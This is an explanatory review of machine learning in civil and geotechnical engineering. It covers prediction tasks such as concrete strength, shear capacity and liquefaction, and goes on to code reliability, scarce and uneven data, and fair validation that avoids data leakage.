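# Reliability of machine learning in civil and geotechnical engineering: validation, scarce data and use in design

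## What do these models predict, and how do engineers keep structures safe without them?

Civil engineers have to estimate quantities they cannot measure beforehand, such as the load at which a beam will break or the strength a batch of concrete will reach in a month. For most of the last century they calculated these from formulas, many of which are now in design codes, the standards for checking that a structure is safe. Since about 1990 researchers have also tried machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a predictor, called a learned model, to the results of past tests. Interest has grown quickly. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Geotechnical Engineering*, da Silva and Castro searched an index of academic journals for work on AI in geotechnical engineering, the branch that deals with soil, rock and foundations, and found 13 articles from 2019 and 50 from 2024.

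### Four prediction tasks

Predicting concrete strength is the simplest of the tasks. Concrete keeps hardening for months after pouring, at a rate that depends on its recipe, and engineers usually find its strength by casting samples, waiting and crushing them. The field's standard dataset is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007), which anyone can download and which goes back to a 1998 paper by I-Cheng Yeh. Each of its 1,030 rows gives the kilograms of seven ingredients in a cubic metre of the mix: cement, blast-furnace slag, fly ash, water, superplasticiser, coarse aggregate and fine aggregate. (Slag and fly ash are industrial by-products that replace part of the cement; a superplasticiser lets the wet mix flow with less water.) The row also gives the sample's age, from 1 to 365 days, and its measured compressive strength in megapascals (MPa). A model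 predicts the strength from the other eight numbers. The rows don't record the curing temperature or which laboratory crushed the sample.

Structural engineers also need to know the capacity of members such as beams, slabs, columns and walls. They can predict bending capacity well. Shear failure, in which a beam splits along a diagonal crack, often with little warning, is harder to predict because several mechanisms resist the crack at once. *Machine Learning for Shear Strength of Reinforced Concrete Beams* uses 1,436 tests of beams and one-way slabs to predict shear strength from up to ten inputs describing the geometry, materials, reinforcement and load position. In a related failure, a column punches through a flat slab that rests directly on it. *Comparative Analysis of Shear Strength Prediction Models for Reinforced Concrete Slab-Column Connections* (2023) predicts the load this joint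 can carry from the slab depth, the column size, the ratio of shear span to depth, the strength and quantity of the longitudinal steel, and the concrete strength.

For walls that resist earthquakes, these models predict how far a wall can sway before it loses its strength. Engineers express this limit as drift capacity, the sideways movement divided by the wall's height. *Beyond development* (Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues, 2024) uses 164 tests of walls that wholly or partly met the American rules for special earthquake-resisting walls. It predicts drift capacity from eleven inputs, including the wall's slenderness, shear stress, vertical load and steel spacing. *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine* (2023) uses 286 walls that failed in shear or in a mix of shear and bending, and predicts the displacement just before failure.

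Soil is a different problem because the engineer did not make the material and sees very little of it. In a common site test, the cone penetration test (CPT), a rig pushes an instrumented cone into the ground and records the resistance and the friction on the cone's sleeve at each depth. A learned model can use these measurements to find the depths at which one soil layer ends and the next begins. Sheil, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence transformations in geotechnics* that a method using one long-established index of soil behaviour found these boundaries more reliably than methods using resistance and friction jointly. They think this is probably because earlier researchers had calibrated the index against large databases of classified soils, so it already incorporated their knowledge. Other models replace slow laboratory tests. Da Silva and Castro cite neural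 networks that predict the compression index of fine soils, which governs how much a clay layer settles under load, with an R² (a measure of fit, explained below) above 0.80.

Ground failure includes liquefaction, lateral spreading and landslides. Liquefaction happens when earthquake shaking raises the water pressure between the grains of loose, wet sand and the sand loses its strength. On a gentle slope or beside a river, this can cause lateral spreading, in which the ground above slides sideways by centimetres or metres. A typical liquefaction model uses the intensity of shaking at the site, the earthquake's magnitude, the depth of the groundwater and the CPT record to classify the site as liquefied or not. A lateral-spreading model adds the slope of the ground or the distance to the river bank, and may predict the displacement in metres. For slopes, Sheil and colleagues list models that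 estimate the factor of safety (the ratio of the forces holding a slope up to those pulling it down), the time of failure, or the landslide hazard across a whole region.

### How the algorithms fit a model

Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks turn up again and again in this literature.

A random forest combines many decision trees. To build a tree, the algorithm takes the training rows, the data used for fitting, and tries the possible ways of splitting them in two with a rule on a single input, such as water above or below 180 kg/m³ or age above or below 14 days. It keeps the split that leaves the strengths within each group most alike, measured by their squared distance from the group's mean. It then splits each group again, stopping when the groups reach a minimum size or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The tree's prediction for a new mix is the average strength of the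 training mixes in the same group. Changing a few rows can produce quite different rules in a single tree, so the algorithm grows hundreds of trees and averages their predictions. It grows each tree on a random resample of the rows and considers only a random few of the inputs at each split.

Boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the combined prediction of those before it. Suppose the model starts by predicting the average strength in the training data, 36 MPa, for every mix. A mix that measured 50 MPa then has an error of 14. The algorithm fits a small tree to the errors of all the mixes. If this mix lands in a group whose average error is 10, and the analyst has set the algorithm to apply a tenth of each correction, its prediction rises from 36 to 37 MPa. The algorithm then fits the next tree to the remaining errors and continues for hundreds of rounds.

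A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and the results become the inputs to the next layer. Fitting starts from random weights. The algorithm computes the error on the training rows, uses calculus to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps thousands of times. One network in the slab-column comparison uses a different search, particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate sets of weights move at once and drift towards the best set found so far.

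Each method also has settings that the fitting does not determine, such as the number of trees or their depth. Analysts choose these by trial, which also requires data.

### How analysts measure accuracy

A flexible model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly, noise included, and still predict new cases badly. This is overfitting, and to detect it analysts hold back some rows as a test set, which the algorithm never sees during fitting. Two numbers then summarise the errors on those rows. Write y for a measured value, ŷ for the prediction, ȳ for the mean of the measured values and n for the number of rows:

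RMSE = √( Σ(y − ŷ)² / n )

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a model's errors, in the units of the quantity it predicts. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

Esteghamati and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the wall tests and held back 30%. A random forest with just two inputs, slenderness and shear stress, had an R² of 0.78 and an RMSE of 0.30% drift on the training walls, and 0.68 and 0.36% on the test walls. For a wall 3 metres high, 0.36% drift is about 11 millimetres. Another forest, with slenderness and three other inputs in place of shear stress, had a higher R² on the training walls, 0.85, but only 0.51 on the test walls.

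R² also depends on how varied the data are, which matters when comparing studies. A model with an RMSE of 5 MPa has an R² of 1 − 25/256, or 0.90, on concretes whose strengths have a standard deviation of 16 MPa. At a single plant, where the standard deviation might be 7 MPa, the same RMSE gives an R² of 1 − 25/49, or 0.49, because there is less variation to explain.

With 164 walls, a 30% test set holds about 49, so the score can shift noticeably depending on which walls are drawn. Cross-validation uses every row of data for both training and testing. The analyst divides the rows into k groups, often five or ten, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every group has been tested once. Most studies divide the rows at random, which gives a fair test only if the rows are independent of each other.

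### How design codes reach safety

The engineers who wrote the design codes took it for granted that every prediction would be somewhat wrong, and built margins around it. The Eurocodes, ten European standards for the design of load-bearing structures, show how. Their common basis is EN 1990. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the original text, requires for each way a member might fail that

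E_d ≤ R_d

where E_d is the design value of the load effect (a force or a bending moment in the member) and R_d is the design value of the resistance. Both values are deliberately pessimistic, and the pessimism enters in two steps.

The engineer begins with characteristic values. A material's characteristic strength is usually the strength that only 5% of the material would fall below. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) uses a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 10% for concrete strength, which puts the characteristic value at about 84% of the mean. Concrete with a mean strength of 40 MPa therefore has a characteristic strength of about 34 MPa.

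Partial factors then widen the margin. The engineer divides the concrete strength by 1.5, which brings 34 MPa down to about 22.5, and divides the strength of reinforcing steel, a more uniform product, by 1.15. The engineer also multiplies the loads, with recommended factors of 1.35 for permanent loads such as self-weight and 1.5 for variable loads such as people, snow or wind. For a column carrying 100 kilonewtons of permanent load and 60 kilonewtons of variable load, the design load effect is 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 225 kilonewtons, and the column passes if its design resistance is at least that. NSAI's *Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft of the second-generation standard issued in Ireland for comment, sets the design value of a resistance so that the actual resistance has only about a 0.1% chance of being lower.

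Behind the factors stands a target probability. Call the margin g = R − E, the true resistance minus the true load effect; the member fails if g is zero or less. Neither quantity is known exactly, so g has a mean and a standard deviation, and if it follows a normal distribution the reliability index β is the mean divided by the standard deviation. It counts how many standard deviations separate the average case from failure. The failure probability is then

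P_f = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members in ordinary buildings EN 1990 sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, which works out at about 7 failures in 100,000. The matching one-year target is 4.7, or about one in a million. A second generation of Eurocodes is now replacing the first, though the catalogue entry for BSI's *Eurocode* (2002) still gives the older text as the applicable one in the UK during the transition. The new concrete code keeps 3.8, according to *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026).

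EN 1990 describes these probabilities as notional values for comparing designs and calibrating codes, so they should not be read as forecasts. It notes that real failure rates depend heavily on human error, which the partial factors do not account for. The standard gives long experience of building as the main source of these factors, most of which were not derived from probability calculations.

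Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability that the factors achieve. Across 810 design situations, weighted by how common they are, the average β under the simplest of the permitted load-combination rules was 3.74, very near the target. Individual situations ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which by the same formula correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and 3 in a million. Much of that spread comes from using one factor for all variable loads. When they calibrated separate factors for wind, snow and imposed loads, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. They also note that in about twenty years of use, nobody has reported higher failure rates under any of the alternative rules.

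### Code formulas are fitted curves too

Everything above takes for granted some formula that gives the resistance in the first place. For bending, the formula follows closely from mechanics. For shear it does not. *Evaluation of Statistical and Machine Learning Methods on Predicting One-way Shear Strength* (2022) describes the 2019 American concrete code, ACI 318-19, as having adopted a new set of empirical equations for beams, and lists six rival proposals from 2017 alone, built on different ideas of how the beam fails. Wall drift is another case. Before anyone tried a random forest on it, Abdullah and Wallace had fitted an equation to tests in 2019:

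drift capacity (%) = 3.85 − λ/α − v/(10√f′c)

Here λ is the wall's slenderness ratio, α a coefficient, v the peak shear stress and f′c the concrete strength. The random forest with an R² of 0.68 uses the same two inputs, λ and v/√f′c. It also fits a surface to much the same kind of data, but an algorithm determined the surface's shape instead of an engineer.

The contrast between "physics" and "data" is therefore less sharp than it first looks. A learned model adds flexibility, because it can fit curves, thresholds and interactions that nobody had to think of in advance. But an engineer can work the drift equation by hand, see that more shear stress means less drift, and know what the equation will do for a wall slightly outside the tests. The engineer can't do any of this directly with a forest of several hundred trees. A code formula also has years of use behind it and its own partial factor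 on resistance, which covers, among other things, the error of the formula itself. If a learned model replaces the formula, the old factor no longer has any basis, and somebody has to derive a new one from tests.

### The case for using learned models

The best argument for learned models is that predictions with less scatter save material at the same level of safety. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) shows how, using two conventional shear formulas calibrated against tests to the same target reliability. A modified version of the Eurocode 2 formula needed a partial factor of 1.53. The formula in Model Code 2010, an international model for concrete codes, predicted the tests more accurately and needed only 1.36, so engineers could count on about 13% more resistance on average. By the same reasoning, a learned model should need a smaller factor if it really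 does predict more accurately than the code.

There is evidence that learned models can be more accurate. In the slab-column comparison, the network tuned by particle swarm optimisation beat the other models and the design codes. The comparison with the codes is slightly unfair, since some code formulas are deliberately conservative. In Köhler and colleagues' figures, steel members in bending are on average 15% stronger than calculated. Sheil and colleagues give a better example from geotechnical engineering, which compares a learned model with the offshore industry's standard method for predicting how a pile will drive into the seabed. The learned model kept an established physical simulation of the hammer blow unchanged and had much smaller errors, but the test covered only one pile, which was not in the model's training data.

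A learned model's speed matters most when the alternative is a slow simulation. A regional rockfall hazard map, for example, may need hundreds of thousands of runs. That is far too many for a detailed numerical model, but a learned model that imitates it can do them in a fraction of the computing time.

Learned models can also use information that formulas leave out, such as geophysical surveys alongside borings, or ten measurements of a beam where a formula might use four or five. On 3,512 computer simulations of slotted steel channels, Esteghamati and colleagues found that tree-based models had an RMSE about a quarter as large as that of linear models under ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. This advantage disappeared when the team kept whole combinations of thickness and slot length out of the training data. Extra inputs did not help with the walls, where the forest that used only slenderness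 and shear stress did best on the test set.

How much a learned model could improve predictions depends on how inaccurate the present formula is. Köhler and colleagues put the coefficient of variation of model error, the ratio of measured to predicted resistance, at 5% for steel in bending and 7% for concrete in bending, so a better predictor could change little for either. For masonry it is 18% and for piles 20%. The uncertainty in wind and snow load models is 26%, and no model of strength will reduce that.

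## How much data do the models learn from, and how uneven is it?

Machine learning models can help most where the predictions of existing formulas scatter widely, as they do for masonry, but few data are available there. *Machine learning based determination of lateral displacement*, by Inqiad, Dev and Mustafa, uses 152 test results to predict how far reinforced masonry walls move sideways, which is an ordinary number for structural engineering.

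### How many rows there are

Concrete has the most data because a sample costs little to cast and crush. Published concrete datasets usually hold from several hundred to about a thousand mixes, according to *Influence of Data Structure on Prediction Error* (2026), which compares 15 datasets ranging from several dozen rows to 7,083. The largest comes from actual production and records 17 inputs for each mix, along with the strength of a 100-millimetre cube at 28 days.

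Datasets for less common materials are smaller. Alkali-activated concrete replaces most or all of the Portland cement with industrial by-products, which harden in an alkaline solution. *Machine Learning for Alkali-Activated Concrete* (Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal, 2026) began with a public collection of 1,630 mixes from 106 publications, but only 963 mixes, from 86 publications, had a usable 28-day strength.

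Datasets of tests on structural members run to a few hundred results. Aladsani, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Drift Capacity of Reinforced Concrete Walls*, had 164 walls. Headed studs are short steel connectors that engineers weld to a beam and cast into the slab above so that the two bend together. Data on them come from push-out tests, in which a machine pushes a steel section past the slabs attached to it until the studs or the concrete around them fail. Degtyarev and Hicks (2022), in *Reliability-based design shear resistance of headed studs in solid slabs*, trace how the number of tests grew. The formula that American and European design rules adapted came from 48 tests. One team later fitted a neural network to 234, and another fitted boosted trees to 1,092. Engineers in this field have long worked with small datasets, but their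 models are now more flexible, and a forest of several hundred trees needs far more tests than a formula with two or three coefficients.

In rock engineering, *Algorithmic Geology* (2024) found recent models trained on a few hundred rows of data, and one trained on only 80.

### Why failures are scarce

Engineers cannot get enough data by observing real structures, because few of them fail. If 10,000 ordinary building members exactly met EN 1990's reliability target, the expected number of failures over 50 years would be less than one. Collapses are also hard to use as data, because nobody knows exactly what load the member was carrying or how strong its concrete was. Many collapses involve human error, which makes them of little use for judging the accuracy of the resistance formula.

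Laboratory data are slow to collect because researchers have to build each member before they can break it. Most structural tests need full- or half-scale specimens, and teams often have to repeat them to cover other materials or correct a faulty set-up (Jahed Armaghani and Rasekh, 2025, *Editorial Scope*). Collecting data underground is slower still. A tunnel-boring machine logs its own operation, but a researcher who wants to predict its progress has to go back to the project, map the rock face panel by panel, run field tests and carry blocks of rock to a laboratory. Some events are both rare and dangerous to be near, such as rockbursts, in which the rock around an excavation suddenly releases stored energy.

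Large specimens are expensive to test, so researchers tend to use small ones, which are imperfect substitutes for large members. For example, deep concrete beams without shear reinforcement fail at a lower average shear stress than shallow ones. If most beams in a dataset are shallow, the model has little data to learn how quickly that stress falls with depth.

### Rows that do not match

Nearly all of these datasets combine results from many laboratories, which differ in what they test and record. The alkali-activated concrete specimens were 700 cubes and 269 cylinders. A cylinder breaks at a lower stress than a cube of the same concrete, so Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal divided the cylinder strengths by 0.82. That factor comes mainly from ordinary Portland-cement concrete, and they describe its use here as an approximation. The choice of factor changes the highest strengths most. The highest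 strength reported in the source papers was 82.5 MPa, which the conversion raised to 100.6 MPa, the highest value in the modelling table. If the right factor for that mix were 0.90, the value would be about 92 MPa.

They also included specimen shape as an input, and it influenced their boosted-tree model's predictions more than any other input except slag content. Most studies use a single shape, so this input may partly identify the study a row came from, including that laboratory's habits and testing standard.

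Missing inputs also make the data uneven. In the original collection, slag content is blank for 64% of the mixes, and the content of metakaolin, a heat-treated clay, is blank for 96%. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal filled these blanks with zeros, which is reasonable because a paper that lists no slag almost certainly used none. Curing time is blank for 32% of the mixes, and because all concrete cures for some time, they filled those blanks with the median. Roughly a third of the rows therefore have the same made-up curing time, and the model was trained on it as if it had been measured. Curing time ranked fourth in influence among the inputs. Zeros can also be misleading, since a missing curing temperature becomes 0 °C, but this affected at most one row in a thousand.

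The stud tests have a similar gap. Many laboratories never measured the stiffness of the concrete, so the database contains a value calculated from its strength. That value adds almost no information beyond the strength itself, and Degtyarev and Hicks got better predictions without it. Sometimes the output is also partly assumed. Where a laboratory stopped its test before the wall failed, *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine* uses the displacement at 80% of the peak shear force as the displacement at failure.

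The alkali-activated data also have no usable record of mixing order, aggregate source or how the laboratory stored its materials. Each of these can shift all of one laboratory's results up or down together.

Researchers can be stricter about which data they include, but this leaves a smaller dataset. Degtyarev and Hicks did not use the collection of 1,092 stud tests because many of its specimens broke the Eurocode's rules for a standard push-out test. They used 242 tests in normal concrete and 90 in lightweight concrete. A single model trained on both groups predicted worse than two separate models, even though it had more data.

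### Data from the ground

Ching and Phoon (2024), in *Recent advancements in data-driven site characterization*, call geotechnical site data "ugly" and describe them with the acronym MUSIC-3X: multivariate, uncertain and unique, sparse, incomplete, possibly corrupted, and variable in three dimensions.

Data from an offshore airport built on soft clay in Japan illustrate most of these terms. Saito, Otake and Wu (2025), in *Tabular foundation model for GEOAI benchmark problems BM/AirportSoilProperties/2/2025*, use the site's records, which cover 2,922 boreholes and 67,760 soil samples over an area 10 kilometres square. The data are multivariate because the investigation measured eleven properties, and incomplete because it did not measure all eleven on every sample. Six of the properties, such as water content and unit weight, are cheap to measure and common in the records. The other five,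 which include the strength and compressibility that a designer most needs, cost more and appear less often.

Boreholes are sparse even at this site. Its most densely sampled part, 300 metres square, has 51, or about one for every 1,800 square metres. Neighbouring boreholes there are about 40 metres apart, so a fair-sized building could fit between them. Most projects have far fewer boreholes.

The measurements are uncertain partly because drilling and lifting a sample disturb the soil before anyone tests it. Corruption includes mistakes such as a wrong unit or a mistyped depth.

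Site uniqueness is the hardest property of the data for a learned model to handle. *Constructing a Site-Specific Multivariate Probability Distribution* (Ching and Phoon, 2020) starts from the observation that correlations between soil properties differ from site to site. The link between water content and strength in one clay may not hold in another, so adding records from other sites can dilute the relevant ones. Saito and colleagues found that smaller sets of records from the airport itself often gave better predictions than a larger worldwide database.

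In rock engineering, the inputs may depend on who recorded them. Engineers describe a rock mass with ratings that combine measurements and judgement, such as the rock mass rating or the geological strength index. *Algorithmic Geology* describes these ratings as subjective and imprecise, and reports that each mining or consulting company has its own confidential guidelines for assigning them. Two companies may therefore give the same rating to different rock.

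### What more data buys

The 2026 comparison of 15 datasets tested how much these differences matter. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the inputs by four statistical measures of relevance. They then fitted a neural network, a random forest and a support vector model to the top two inputs, the top three, and so on, and recorded the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the prediction errors. The support vector model fits a smooth function and ignores errors below a set tolerance.

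The first few inputs reduced the error, but adding more left it level or raised it slightly. On the 7,083 production records, the support vector model did best with four inputs, with an average error of 3.5 MPa, compared with 4.0 MPa with all 17. Errors were generally lower and steadier on larger datasets, and higher on datasets with a wide range of strengths. They differed much more between datasets than between algorithms. The best average error was about 2 MPa on one dataset and about 25 MPa on another, which covered complex materials and a broad range of strengths. The neural network was also unstable on that second dataset. Its average errors in four fits with the same eight inputs were 60, 119, 153 and 164 MPa, while the random forest's stayed near 28 MPa.

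*Influence of Data Structure on Prediction Error* also offers an equation that predicts the error from the number of rows, the number of inputs and the strength range. It deserves little weight because it has 15 coefficients but is based on only 15 datasets, with at most 15 different sizes and strength ranges, so it is open to the same overfitting as the models it describes. The researchers present it as a summary of these datasets, not a universal law. Another weakness of the comparison is that the datasets differ in much more than size. The largest, for example, is the only one from production.

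A cleaner test keeps the source fixed and changes only the number of training rows. *Using machine learning to predict concrete's strength* (Ouyang, Song and colleagues, 2021) did this with 10,264 commercial concretes. It fitted a third-degree polynomial, a network with seven hidden units and a forest of 16 trees to growing portions of the data. A training set counted as large enough once its validation error came within one standard deviation of the final value. The polynomial needed 2,680 rows, the network 3,010 and the forest 4,070. At the largest training size, the forest was the most accurate and still improving, while the other two had levelled off. These were small models even in 2021, and the thresholds would differ for others. Still, the polynomial's threshold, the lowest of the three, is about 16 times the number of walls that Aladsani and colleagues had.

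With all the training data, the three models reached an R² of 0.59 to 0.62. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal reported 0.80 for boosted trees trained on 770 alkali-activated mixes and tested on a random 193, but the score fell sharply when they held out whole studies. Much of the gap between the models' scores and 0.80 comes from the difference in spread between the two datasets. Most of the commercial concretes had strengths between 30 and 60 MPa, and 90% of the forest's errors were within 7.2 MPa, which implies an RMSE of about 4.4 MPa. The alkali-activated strengths had a standard deviation of 16 MPa, and the RMSE was 7.2 MPa. The larger commercial dataset therefore had smaller errors but a lower R².

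Small datasets also make the score unreliable. *Algorithmic Geology* used a computer program to generate about 5,000 slope-stability results, then trained models on samples of 100 to 4,950 of them. The researchers shuffled each sample in four ways before dividing it into training and test sets. With a few hundred rows, the score depended heavily on the shuffle, and the four scores converged only at about 1,500 rows. The generated data contain no measurement error or differences between laboratories, so real test data would probably need more rows.

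### Rows from the same study

Counting rows also overstates how much information a dataset contains. Mixes from one paper share a laboratory, a batch of cement and a set of habits, so their results tend to be high or low together. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per study, and ρ is the correlation between two rows of the same study. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent rows, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If the rows come in correlated groups of m, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each row shares part of its deviation with the m − 1 others in its group. The effective sample size is the number of independent rows that would give an equally precise average.

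The alkali-activated dataset has 963 rows from 86 studies, or about 11.2 per study. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal do not report a within-study correlation, so this estimate assumes 0.5. Dividing 963 by the design effect, 1 + 10.2 × 0.5 = 6.1, gives the equivalent of about 158 independent rows. The result would be about 317 with a correlation of 0.2 and about 105 with 0.8.

The formula also shows that new studies would help more than extra mixes in the existing ones. If each of the 86 studies had tested twice as many mixes, there would be 1,926 rows, but the effective number would rise only from 158 to about 165. Doubling the number of studies, still averaging 11.2 mixes each, would double it to 316.

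The calculation is rough, partly because it assumes that all studies are the same size. One contributed a single mix, and unequal sizes lower the effective number further. The calculation also treats separate papers as independent, although one laboratory may have written several of them. It is exact only for an average, and a learned model estimates something more complicated. If a study varies only the water content, the laboratory's shared error cancels when the model compares those mixes, so the model may estimate the effect of water better than expected from 158 rows. The formula is most relevant to predicting the overall level of a new laboratory's results, where accuracy depends mainly on how many laboratories the data already include.

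### Who holds the data

It would be easier to collect data from more studies if the owners published it, as some do. *Push test database of headed stud connectors embedded in solid concrete slabs* (Hicks, 2021) put the 242 stud tests online for anyone to use in reliability analysis or machine learning. *Database of push tests on specimens with headed stud shear connectors* (Hicks, 2023) added 464 more tests, for slabs cast on profiled steel decking. Anyone can also download the 1,630 alkali-activated mixes.

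Large industrial records are harder to get. Ouyang and colleagues could not publish their 10,264 mixes, for legal or ethical reasons, and offer them only on request. Peng, Borela and colleagues (2026), in *Geotechnical Property Characterization during Microtunneling*, used monitoring records from the construction of small remotely driven tunnels. Confidentiality terms set by their industry partners kept them from releasing the records, so they offer synthetic datasets and their code instead. Other researchers can rerun the method on the synthetic data but cannot check its results on the real tunnels.

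Common file formats solve part of the problem. British site-investigation firms have exchanged borehole and laboratory records in the AGS format since the 1990s, and American engineers have developed a similar standard called DIGGS. With these formats, a computer can read strength tests from different firms in the same way. The formats cannot fill in missing data, such as an unrecorded curing temperature, and they do not require anyone to share files. Jahed Armaghani and Rasekh note that, outside such formats, researchers spend much of their time reconciling labels, units and test procedures.

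A ground investigation usually belongs to the client who paid for it, and the client has reasons not to share the records. They may reveal commercial information or details of a sensitive structure, and publishing them could give another party evidence for a claim if something later goes wrong. The firm that shares takes on these risks, while most of the benefit goes to others. Phoon and Shuku (2024), in *Future of Machine Learning in Geotechnics (FOMLIG), 5-6 Dec 2023, Okayama, Japan*, report the view at that workshop that data sharing will grow only with stronger evidence of its value to practice and better protection of privacy.

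## How can a model's accuracy be tested fairly?

Because few firms share their records, most researchers have to build and test a model on the same small, uneven collection of data. The test score is a trustworthy estimate of how well the model will do on future cases only if the test rows differ from the training rows in the way that future cases will. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a guide aimed mainly at medical researchers, advise deciding what will be new when the model is used before dividing the data. For a model of concrete, the new case might be next week's batch from a plant that supplied training data, or a mix from a laboratory that supplied none. The usual random split tests the model on new rows from sources it was trained on.

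### How a random split leaks information

Data leakage happens when a model receives information in training that it would not have when used on a new case. Suppose a laboratory publishes results for ten mixes, each with 400 kg/m³ of binder and cured for a day at 60 °C. Its crushed rock is unusually strong, so every result is about 8 MPa higher than the same recipe would give elsewhere. The dataset has no column for the rock. An analyst pools these ten rows with those from many other studies and randomly selects 80% of the rows for training. On average, eight of the laboratory's ten rows go into training and two into the test set.

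During fitting, the algorithm puts the rows with this binder content and curing into a group of their own because their strengths are high. The two test rows fall into the same group, so the model predicts them well, including the extra 8 MPa from the rock. This improves the test score, but if another laboratory used the same recipe with ordinary rock, the prediction would be 8 MPa too high.

In a study with 11 mixes, the chance that a test row has none of its ten companions in the training set is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million.

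A test can also be too easy when a dataset includes one mix at several ages. If the 7-day and 90-day results are in training and the 28-day result is in the test set, the model only has to estimate a value between two known strengths of the same concrete. An engineer designing a new mix would not have those two results. The field's standard concrete dataset is open to this problem because 419 of its 1,030 rows are 28-day results and many of the others are the same mixes at other ages.

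Soil measurements from the same site are often correlated, so a random split can overstate a model's accuracy at new sites. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) gives an illustrative example with 200 cone penetration soundings, 40 at each of five sites, and a classifier that identifies layers likely to liquefy. A random split puts about 32 soundings from each site into the training set and 8 into the test set, and the classifier scores 92%. Soil properties are typically correlated over horizontal distances of 50 to 100 metres, and a test sounding may be only 20 to 50 metres from a training sounding. The 92% therefore measures how well the classifier interpolates between nearby soundings. To estimate its accuracy at a new site, the engineer would train on three of the sites and test on the other two.

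Data can also be grouped by test condition. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) deals with pressure recordings from pipes that carry gas and liquid together. Recordings made at the same gas and liquid speeds resemble each other far more than recordings made seconds apart at different speeds, so a fair test holds out all recordings made at a given pair of speeds.

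### Other leaks, and how much they matter

Information can also leak while the analyst is preparing the data or choosing the model.

Test data can influence training if the analyst fills gaps before splitting the dataset. For example, replacing missing curing times with the median of the whole column lets the test rows help set a value used in training. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal did this in the first submitted version of their alkali-activated concrete study. They then rebuilt the analysis to calculate the median from the training rows alone, recalculating it whenever those rows changed.

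Choosing inputs before splitting the data is a similar mistake. If an analyst ranks 100 candidate inputs by their correlation with strength across all the rows and keeps the best ten, some of those ten will be there because they happened to correlate with strength in the test rows.

Tuning a model on the test data overstates its accuracy. If an analyst tries many settings, scores each on the test set and reports the best, that score is partly luck, because some settings will happen to suit those particular rows. Trying several random splits and reporting the best has the same effect. In Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal's five-fold cross-validation, R² had a standard deviation of 0.05 between folds. With that much scatter, the best of ten random splits would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one, which would turn an R² of 0.75 into about 0.83.

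Duplicate records can also leak test data into the training set. When researchers compile results from many papers, they may enter the same specimen twice, for instance because a laboratory published it in both a conference paper and a journal article. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a flexible model can reproduce the answer it was trained on.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured these effects on 2,047 public classification datasets by running a correct cross-validation on each and then repeating it with one deliberate mistake. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Preparing the data on all the rows, for example by rescaling the inputs, changed AUC by 0.005 or less. Choosing inputs on all the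 rows mattered little in ordinary datasets but added 0.018 on average where there was more than one input for every ten rows. Keeping whichever model did best on the test data added 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the random choices) added 0.045. Duplicates added more than 0.07 in extreme cases and inflated the scores of decision trees much more than those of simple models.

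The typical dataset in this experiment had about 1,900 rows. The gain from choosing a lucky seed disappeared by 5,000 rows, so it should be larger in a dataset of 164 walls. Roth leaves open how the results carry over to grouped or spatial data, which most civil engineering data are. Leakage is common in research generally, and Roth cites a running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had found it in 648 papers across 30 fields by mid-2024.

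### Grouped, spatial and nested validation

In grouped validation, the analyst labels each row of data by its study, mix or site and assigns whole groups, not individual rows, to the cross-validation folds. If there are few groups, the analyst can hold out one at a time, which is called leave-one-study-out or leave-one-site-out validation.

| Design | What stays out of training | New cases it represents |
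|---|---|---|
| Random split or random folds | Scattered rows | More rows from sources already in the data |
| Grouped folds | Several whole studies, mixes or sites at a time | New studies, mixes or sites |
| Leave one group out | One whole study or site at a time | The same, where groups are few |
| Spatial blocks | Everything within a patch of ground | Ground too far from existing soundings to resemble them |
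| Nested validation | Rows or groups that play no part in choosing settings | Any of the above, where the analyst tunes the model |

The way the data are grouped for testing has to match the model's intended use. Holding out one mix at a time, while the rest of its study stays in the training data, tests the model on a new recipe from a known laboratory. Holding out the whole study comes close to testing it on a new laboratory. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal grouped their data by publication, and they point out that two papers from one laboratory then count as separate groups, which makes their test slightly too easy.

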